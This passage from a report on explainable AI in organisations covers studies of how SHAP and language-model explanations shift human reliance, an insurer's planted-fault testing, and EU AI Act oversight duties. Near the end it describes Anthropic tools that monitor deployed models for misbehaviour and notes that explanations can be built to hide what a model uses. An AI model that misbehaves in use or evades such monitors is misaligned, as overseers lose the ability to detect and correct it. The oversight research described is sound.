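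The participants were members of the public, not professionals at work. Most had little familiarity with AI or with applications for a higher credit limit, and they answered the test questions straight after their practice. A claims handler may know the subject better but have no time to ask a chatbot questions, and without them it can't correct the handler's misunderstandings. The study measured understanding, not whether anyone made better decisions.

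The insurer could apply the principle without the chatbot. Beside the 22.5 points for claim amount, it could add a link labelled "Would a smaller claim have scored lower?" The link would open a sentence explaining that the points compare this claim with other people's claims, and then show the model's scores for a range of amounts. The insurer should not judge the change by how complete the panel seems to staff. In the online test, people who learned only the limits of the SHAP chart rated it as less detailed than people who had the note, although they understood it better.

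### When clinicians accept more advice

Designers often respond to complaints about technical charts by adding an explanation in the user's professional language. In a comparison published in 2025, clinicians received AI results alone, with a SHAP chart, or with both a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. Acceptance was measured by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the AI's. Someone who changes an estimate from 40 to 55 after seeing AI advice of 60 has moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75.

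| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability, all clinicians (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Faculty, the most senior group, changed most. The rise among fellows was small enough to be due to chance. Trust and satisfaction also rose, but higher trust and satisfaction did not always mean greater acceptance. In surgical departments, satisfaction with the explanation rose from 18.0 to 31.0, while weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, an increase that could also be due to chance.

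Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice was better than the clinician's first answer. Weight of advice doesn't measure this, because it rises equally whether a doctor adopts a good recommendation or a bad one. Usability, trust and satisfaction don't measure it either. The comparison is good evidence that clinical text persuades clinicians, but a hospital should want that only if it also has evidence that they can still reject bad advice.

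Part of the effect may come from using words instead of a chart. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with a rival method than with SHAP. Once the researchers took the format into account, the only remaining difference was between the rival method in text and SHAP as a chart. So a hospital that adds clinical text and sees trust rise can't assume the medical content caused the increase.

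*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* proposes going further, with explanations that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of describing how the algorithm decided. The paper bases its design principles on fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts, and illustrates the principles with mock-ups. Staff may well find such explanations more useful, but a language model can usually produce a reason why a recommendation makes sense, even when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers therefore especially need to test these explanations with wrong recommendations.

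A study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 included such a test. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with these explanations and by 14.6 per cent with the AI's answer alone.

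Primary care physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with the written explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations. Expertise probably explains much of the contrast between the two groups, but their tasks also differed. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of listing the diseases a picture might show.

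### One panel, two verdicts

An organisation can test how its own explanation panel affects decisions by scoring responses to right and wrong outputs separately. Suppose the insurer takes 200 closed claims for which it knows the right answer, and the model was right in 160 of them. One group of handlers sees the outputs alone, and a similar group sees them with the explanation panel. Each handler accepts or rejects each output. The insurer counts rejecting a wrong output as a correct decision and rejecting a right one as an error.

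| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 160) | 128 | 144 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 40) | 16 | 26 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 152 (76%) | 158 (79%) |
| Wrong outputs caught (of 40) | 24 (60%) | 14 (35%) |

The panel works as a decision aid because it raises accuracy by three points, but handlers catch far fewer of the model's mistakes with it, so it fails as a safeguard. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would recommend it for both purposes.

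The panel raises accuracy only because most of the model's outputs are right. It moves handlers towards accepting every output without reading anything, which would make them right 80 per cent of the time but catch no mistakes. If acceptance rates stayed the same, the panel would reduce accuracy once the model was right in fewer than about 71 per cent of cases.

Whether to keep the panel can depend on how bad each kind of error is. The panel prevents 16 wrongful rejections but adds ten wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrongful acceptance is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. It may be worth having for sorting routine claims, but not if the company tells its regulator that handlers are there to catch the model's mistakes.

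Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps to show what has changed. It separates people's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas as

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For the insurer, H is the share of right outputs that handlers accept, and F is the share of wrong ones. Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The panel lowers d′, the handlers' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, from 1.09 to 0.90. It also lowers their threshold for accepting an output, c, from −0.29 to −0.83, so they accept outputs much more readily.

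These figures are rough because the test had only 40 wrong outputs. If the decisions were independent, the fall in mistakes caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 points, and the rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance. An insurer that cares mainly about safety should include more wrong outputs in the test than handlers would normally see, and calculate the two rates separately.

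*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports separate measures of this kind for 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time, so they gave up a correct answer in about a third of those cases. A hospital that relied on physicians to catch CORA's errors would therefore have a weak safeguard, despite the large gain in average accuracy.

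### Showing evidence instead of an answer

People may agree too readily with a recommendation because they see it before they have thought about the case. One response is to leave the recommendation out. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that present competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each. In the insurer's case, the screen might list the evidence that a claim needs a specialist and the evidence that it is routine, and let the handler decide.

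Benk and Miller tested a version of this idea with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, and others had a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Depending on the group, the AI gave a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or evidence without a recommendation.

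Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The threshold for saying that a theme was present fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. It fell by 0.09 with evidence and no recommendation, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that this design keeps people's standards where they would be without AI. But a fall of about 0.2, as large as the one with a recommendation alone, is also within their margin of error.

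A lower threshold isn't always worse. People without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved them closer to an even balance between false positives and misses. That shift would be bad for a police analyst identifying suspects, where a false match is the greater harm, but possibly good for a nurse deciding whom to check. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task shifted their thresholds just as much. Their participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about experienced clinicians.

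People took 48.5 seconds per case when they had only the evidence and 28.9 seconds when they had only a recommendation. Across 1,000 claims, the difference would add up to more than five hours. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence for and against takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. The extra time is easier to justify for a few costly decisions than for every case.

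A less drastic change is to keep the recommendation and put the source material next to it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims using a screen that showed an AI's verdict, an explanation and the underlying documents. About two thirds opened every document, and people could judge the AI's output well whichever kind of explanation they had. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. The documents may not be the cause, because people may have opened them when they already doubted the advice. Busy staff would probably open fewer documents than the people in the experiment did.

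CORA's results show how source material can also mislead. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. Their ratings were informative, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But when CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the ratings went with very different behaviour:

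| Physician's view of the sources | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 8 of 23 |
| None supports CORA | 23 of 25 |

The numbers are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in its sources. Still, a citation doesn't guarantee safety. Evidence protects people best when they could use it to discover that the output is wrong. If the model based its output on three prior claims, a link to those claims lets the handler check whether they belong to this customer. A link to an article about why prior claims matter would make the output more convincing without helping the handler check it.

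To find out which part of a display affects users' decisions, the insurer could copy the design of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). The study's 35 participants went through 12 medical emergencies: three without AI, three with AI-organised information, and six with that information and a recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. A trial that compares only the finished screen with no screen can't separate the effect of the information from that of the recommendation.

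### Asking for the user's judgement first

Interfaces can also protect independent thinking by hiding the output until the user has recorded a view. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the *Nature Medicine* study relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment. It adds that the findings favour interfaces that ask for the user's hypothesis first.

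This is direct evidence about the order of the steps, but relying less on the AI helps only where it tends to be wrong. Recording their own answers first also did not stop CORA's users from giving up correct ones. The London sepsis simulation used the same order, but its dangerous doses were too obvious to show whether the order helped.

Recording handlers' first answers also lets the insurer see when they changed their minds, which it can't tell from an ordinary log of final decisions. Once it knows how the claims turned out, it can see whether the changes were for the better, and could calculate the same two rates as Chanda and colleagues from real claims.

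Staff may treat the first answer as another compulsory field to get past, like the call-centre workers who typed dummy data. If most first answers arrive within two seconds, or nearly all of them are "unsure", the step has become a formality. The insurer could limit it to claims where a mistake would be expensive, or to a random sample large enough to measure reliance.

### Views for different roles

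Most of the evidence for giving each role its own view of the interface concerns what people want. In *The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management used a set of cards to design explanations. One radiologist designed a version for experts that gave a short list of alternative diagnoses with rankings, only on request, and a version for trainees that gave causes, examples and diagrams after every output and let them ask questions. A physician wanted technical detail for colleagues and metaphors for patients.

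These requests are sensible, but a view designed for one role may still need information that the explanation method can't supply. The trainees' version includes causes, which a feature attribution can't provide, so the hospital would have to take them from medical sources and label them separately. A loan officer in the same study asked for a way to try different inputs and see how the result changed. That request is much easier to meet because the officer can be allowed to rerun the model.

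Small additions to the interface need the same check. Cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* generally liked SHAP charts, though several did not understand the units until someone explained them. They also asked for the normal range of each measurement, which would help them read the patient's values. But SHAP compares the patient with a reference group, and most of that group may fall outside the normal range, so a normal reading can get a large SHAP value. A chart that shows both the normal range and the SHAP values should have a label explaining that the bars come from the comparison with the reference group.

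A recruiting director in the card study wanted detailed explanations when a system is new and shorter ones once staff know it. This would save time, but staff who no longer see the details may not notice when the model changes, so the detailed view should return after each update. Someone outside the role should also check the wording of any tailored view, because the recruiters who redesigned their own report chose comparisons that their managers could not question.

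### Showing how colleagues acted

Several of the doctors and teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues wanted to see whether other users had accepted the AI's recommendation in a case, and why. Doctors thought this could reveal obstacles to treatment that a colleague had already encountered, and a teacher thought it could show differences between students whose records look the same. They cared who the colleague was. One doctor would take a pain specialist's rejection of a drug more seriously than a third-year resident's.

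Another doctor worried that information from other users would spread anecdotes in place of evidence. The child-welfare screeners who objected to a display of similar past cases had a related concern. Nobody interviewed used a working version, so it is not yet known whether such a display improves decisions.

It could also make over-reliance harder to see. If ten colleagues accepted the model's output in similar cases, a handler may take this as ten independent opinions in its favour, although all ten may have followed the same model. The insurer could reduce this risk by showing what colleagues thought before they saw the output and how each case turned out. It should also choose the cases by a fixed rule, because memorable mistakes would otherwise attract more attention than ordinary claims. The supervision meeting is a safer place for a first trial than the live screen, because the handlers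 there have already made their decisions and have time to ask why a colleague disagreed.

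## Overseeing the use of explanations in an organisation

An organisation that shows an explanation beside every model output may come to treat the explanation as proof that a person oversaw the decision. But it shows only that the software produced reasons. The reviewer may have opened it after deciding, or may have accepted a wrong output because the reasons sounded sensible.

An organisation has to judge oversight by what reviewers did and whether they were right. Suppose the insurer rechecks 1,000 closed claims and finds that the model was wrong in 40 of them. If reviewers reversed only three of the 1,000 outputs, they caught at most three of the 40 errors, however many explanations they opened. More reversals would not by themselves show better oversight, because reviewers might be reversing correct outputs, so the insurer needs both rates from the 200-case test described earlier.

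Reviewers also need to know what the organisation wants from them. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) dispute the common view that including a person ensures correct decisions. In their main example, software recommends support for job seekers, and caseworkers make the final choice. The caseworkers may not know or share the goals of the people who chose the software, and they can defeat those goals even if they are allowed to change only a few recommendations.

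In a hypothetical case, the software assesses 1,000 job seekers and recommends 100 for a training course, half of them women. Caseworkers who change 40 of the 1,000 recommendations could take places from 20 women and give them to 20 men. The course would then have 30 women and 70 men, although the caseworkers had agreed with the software 96 per cent of the time. They may have had good reasons, but neither the agreement rate nor the explanations of individual recommendations would show the shift.

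### What each overseer can learn

A case reviewer, an internal model validator and an outside regulator oversee different things, so an explanation that helps one may be of little use to another.

| Overseer | Can learn from explanations | Cannot learn from them | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | Which inputs to check against the file | Whether something important is missing from the inputs | The file, enough time, and authority to reject the output |
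| Model validator | Whether the model relies on implausible inputs | How staff use the explanations | The model itself, the usage log and results of tests with wrong outputs |
| Outside regulator | Whether the organisation can give reasons, and whether they match what it told the customer | Whether anyone considered those reasons before deciding | Cases chosen by the regulator, with records of what reviewers did |

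People who work far from the cases may depend most on explanations. Researchers worked with a European financial institution on monitoring transactions for money laundering. They found that data scientists and investigators, who worked closely with the system, came to trust it through daily experience and used explanations to improve it or to help them decide. Compliance managers and auditors relied on explanations mainly for oversight, documentation and meeting regulations.

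The researchers also concluded that trust influenced how people used explanations, not the other way round. They studied only one institution, so the finding may not hold in all workplaces, but it is a reason not to treat heavy use of explanations as a sign of scrutiny. An auditor who sees that investigators often open explanations still has to find out whether the investigators ever acted on what they saw.

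### Intended purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, makes a distinction similar to the one between intended and actual use. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means a use that departs from this purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The provider's written intention is therefore the one that counts in law, even if the deployer's managers intended something else.

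Both definitions concern the AI system and don't mention explanations. If the provider supplied the explanation panel as part of a credit-scoring system, a loan officer who used the panel in a way the instructions ruled out would arguably be misusing the system. If the bank added SHAP itself, the provider's documents may not cover explanations, and the definitions would help little. The word "misuse" also covers unintended uses that may be harmless or useful, like the Swiss modellers' use of SHAP to improve a simpler model.

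Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to Holistic AI's *Article 13*, the instructions must cover risks from foreseeable misuse and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This is the Act's best provision for addressing unplanned uses of an explanation. A provider that learns that loan officers read attributions as advice on what to change could warn against this in the instructions. Deployers can report such uses by sending the provider the relevant entries from their use registers.

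### Human oversight and the deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions "interpretation tools" only as something to take into account when interpreting the output.

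An explanation alone can't satisfy Article 14, because oversight has to address the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that transparency is one of those requirements.

Making people aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. In the US pneumonia and heart failure experiment, clinicians still followed the model's advice when explanations showed its fault. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and deadlines that determine whether anyone has time to question what it shows.

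When certain systems identify someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the Act bars the deployer from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for some policing and border uses. A regulator can verify compliance by asking for a record of both checks, but two people who rely on the same misleading explanation could make the same mistake.

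The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties cover an unplanned use of an explanation if the instructions forbid it or if it creates a risk that monitoring should detect. But the logs may not record who opened an explanation or what they did next, so a deployer could keep every required log and still not know how people use the explanations.

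Some unplanned uses can change an organisation's legal position. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* explains that anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. Its example is a company that screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft's terms forbid this. The same could happen if a manager used the explanations of a shift-planning tool's absence forecasts to decide whom to dismiss. The company would then arguably have given the tool a new purpose in employment, one of the EU AI Act's high-risk areas.

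### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table uses the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
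| Right to an explanation of a decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions, oversight and deployers' duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Even after these dates, a type of system that was already lawfully on the market can stay exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. The literacy rule now calls for organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Enforcement may also be uneven at first. Several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in 2026.

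Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a list of SHAP values would be inadequate if an employee had changed the result for another reason. An invented reason would also be inadequate.

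It is unclear how much anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The article already applies, but only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until then. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

### The 2025 ruling on credit scores

People refused credit by an automated system can already use EU data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

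The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central requirement to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The company does not have to publish its algorithm. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

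The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company that planned to answer such requests with its SHAP charts would do better to rerun the model with changed inputs.

The ruling covers what the company tells the person about an automated decision. The words "actually applied" rule out substitute reasons like those the German loan consultants gave, at least in a formal answer to a request. The ruling doesn't cover how staff use explanations internally, so it wouldn't apply to an analyst who misread an attribution and changed the lending policy as a result.

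### Bank supervision and the view from finance

Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, banks and other financial institutions will meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. How an institution and its supervisor understand model risk will then largely determine whether anyone looks for unplanned uses of an explanation.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), counts the inappropriate use of a model's outputs as model risk, alongside errors in the model. Its definition of a model is broad enough for a bank to treat SHAP software as one, since the software turns data into figures by a mathematical method. The bank would then have to validate the software and state what staff may use it for. If it registered only the credit model that the software explains, it could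 easily miss an unplanned use of the explanations.

Some people in finance believe the rules are stricter than this. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. Two project managers at one bank said the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. Their comments don't establish that such a ban exists. The ECB's *Guide to internal models*, revised in 2025, sets expectations for machine learning in the models that banks use to calculate capital requirements, including that banks can explain those models. This suggests that the ECB has not banned complex models outright.

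The interviewees ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed by importance. Evite and colleagues conclude that finance professionals will consider a system only if it is accurate and compliant, and that ease of understanding then affects whether people adopt it. The interviewees were mostly from European institutions, and the researchers used the rankings to start a discussion, not to measure how common each view was.

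One interviewee said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A bank that sees it this way may produce explanations that satisfy an auditor but don't help the person reviewing a case. Deadlines can also make explanations less useful to reviewers. Another interviewee said that financial crime investigators had to clear cases in one to three days, which limits how far they can follow up a surprising reason.

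A third interviewee had shown SHAP plots to a business team that was used to regression coefficients and could not understand the plots. The interviewee sorted the inputs by hand into linear, inverse and complex relationships to match the team's way of thinking. Such a translation may be necessary, but it adds a person's judgement to the software's output. A validator who checks only the SHAP calculation would miss any mistake in the version the business team reads.

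### Explanations that look acceptable

Explanations can also mislead an overseer because someone chose or built them to look acceptable. A team might, without intending to deceive, try several comparison groups and present the one that produces the most sensible reasons, or pick example cases in which the model behaves well. Researchers who grouped people's ages into bands showed that people can also deliberately build an explanation that hides what a model uses.

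A validator can guard against this by examining the model directly instead of relying on the team's report. The validator should choose cases at random, fix the comparison group and settings before seeing any results, and recalculate the explanations. They should also check that the model under review gives the same outputs as the one in daily use.

The validator can then test the model without any explanation tool. Suppose a lender's explanations give age almost no weight. The validator takes 500 past applications, changes only the age in each and runs the model again. If 60 decisions change, the model depends on age despite the explanations. If none change, the model may still use something that stands in for age, such as the length of a credit history, so the validator should also compare results for older and younger applicants.

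An outside regulator may not have access to the model, but it can choose the test cases and ask the lender to run them while an inspector watches. This is harder for the lender to prepare for than a request for documents.

### From explaining models to monitoring them

AI developers are finding new purposes for tools first meant to explain models. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, and many hoped to explain fully how it works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic was moving away from this goal towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but the team was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for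 models in use on these tools.

A monitor is easier to test than an explanation because it has a narrower job. Testers can give it cases where they know the model misbehaved and count how many it flags, even if nobody fully understands the model. But Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in ten of 10,000 sessions, and that a monitor flags eight of those ten and 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 108 alerts, of which only eight would be real. The organisation would need other safeguards for the two sessions the monitor missed. It would also have to check that reviewers who see a hundred false alarms don't start dismissing alerts unread.

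### A working routine

An organisation can oversee explanations without a large new department. The insurer could use the following routine for the explanation panel on its claims screen.

1. **Owner.** One named person is responsible for the panel and has the authority to change or remove it. This should not be someone whose bonus depends on how fast handlers close claims.
2. **Use register.** Every quarter, the owner updates the register from the usage log and a few observation sessions, and compares each use with the scope statement.
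3. **Triggers.** Some events call for a review straight away: a retrained model, a new comparison group, a new role with access to the panel, a sudden change in how often people open it, or a complaint about a reason that does not match the model's output.
4. **Planted-fault tests.** Twice a year, 20 handlers each judge 40 closed claims, including ten with wrong outputs. Someone outside the claims department chooses the faults.
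5. **Records.** The insurer keeps each test result and each decision to change the panel. For a sample of live claims, it also keeps the handler's first judgement, the output, the explanation as it appeared on screen and the final decision.

The insurer should save the explanation itself because recalculating it later with a new model or comparison group may give different reasons. The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but customers may dispute a decision after that. Data protection law also limits how long a company can keep personal data, so the insurer needs to set a period it can justify.

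Each test produces 200 decisions about wrong outputs. If handlers caught the error in 60 per cent of them last time and 55 per cent this time, the difference could easily be chance. A fall to 40 per cent would be a good reason to change the panel or take it off the screen while the owner finds out what went wrong.

A rough estimate of the time involved might look like this:

| Task | Hours a year |
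|---|---|
| Updating the register and scope statement, four hours a month | 48 |
| 24 observation sessions, one hour each for an observer and a handler | 48 |
| Two tests, with 20 handlers for two hours each | 80 |
| Preparing and scoring the tests | 30 |
| Four one-hour meetings of five people | 20 |
| **Total** | **226** |

This is about six weeks of one person's work. If the insurer handles 50,000 claims a year, it comes to 16 seconds a claim, which seems reasonable if wrong decisions are expensive. For a team with 500 claims a year, the same work would take 27 minutes a claim. That team could instead run one small test a year, or remove the panel if nobody can name a decision that it improved.

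The routine can itself become a formality. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* points out that everyday work depends partly on management's rules and partly on conventions that staff develop. Handlers may learn to recognise the test claims, or the owner may copy last quarter's register and change the date. If managers use the log to rate individual handlers, people will open the panel to look diligent, and the log will no longer show who needed to open it.

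The owner should therefore report what each review changed, and someone else should occasionally repeat an observation session to check whether the register is accurate. If a year of honest reviews and good test results leads to no changes, the insurer can run the routine less often and keep the triggers. If the tests find problems but nothing changes, the owner probably lacks the authority to act, and more reviews will not help until the insurer fixes that.
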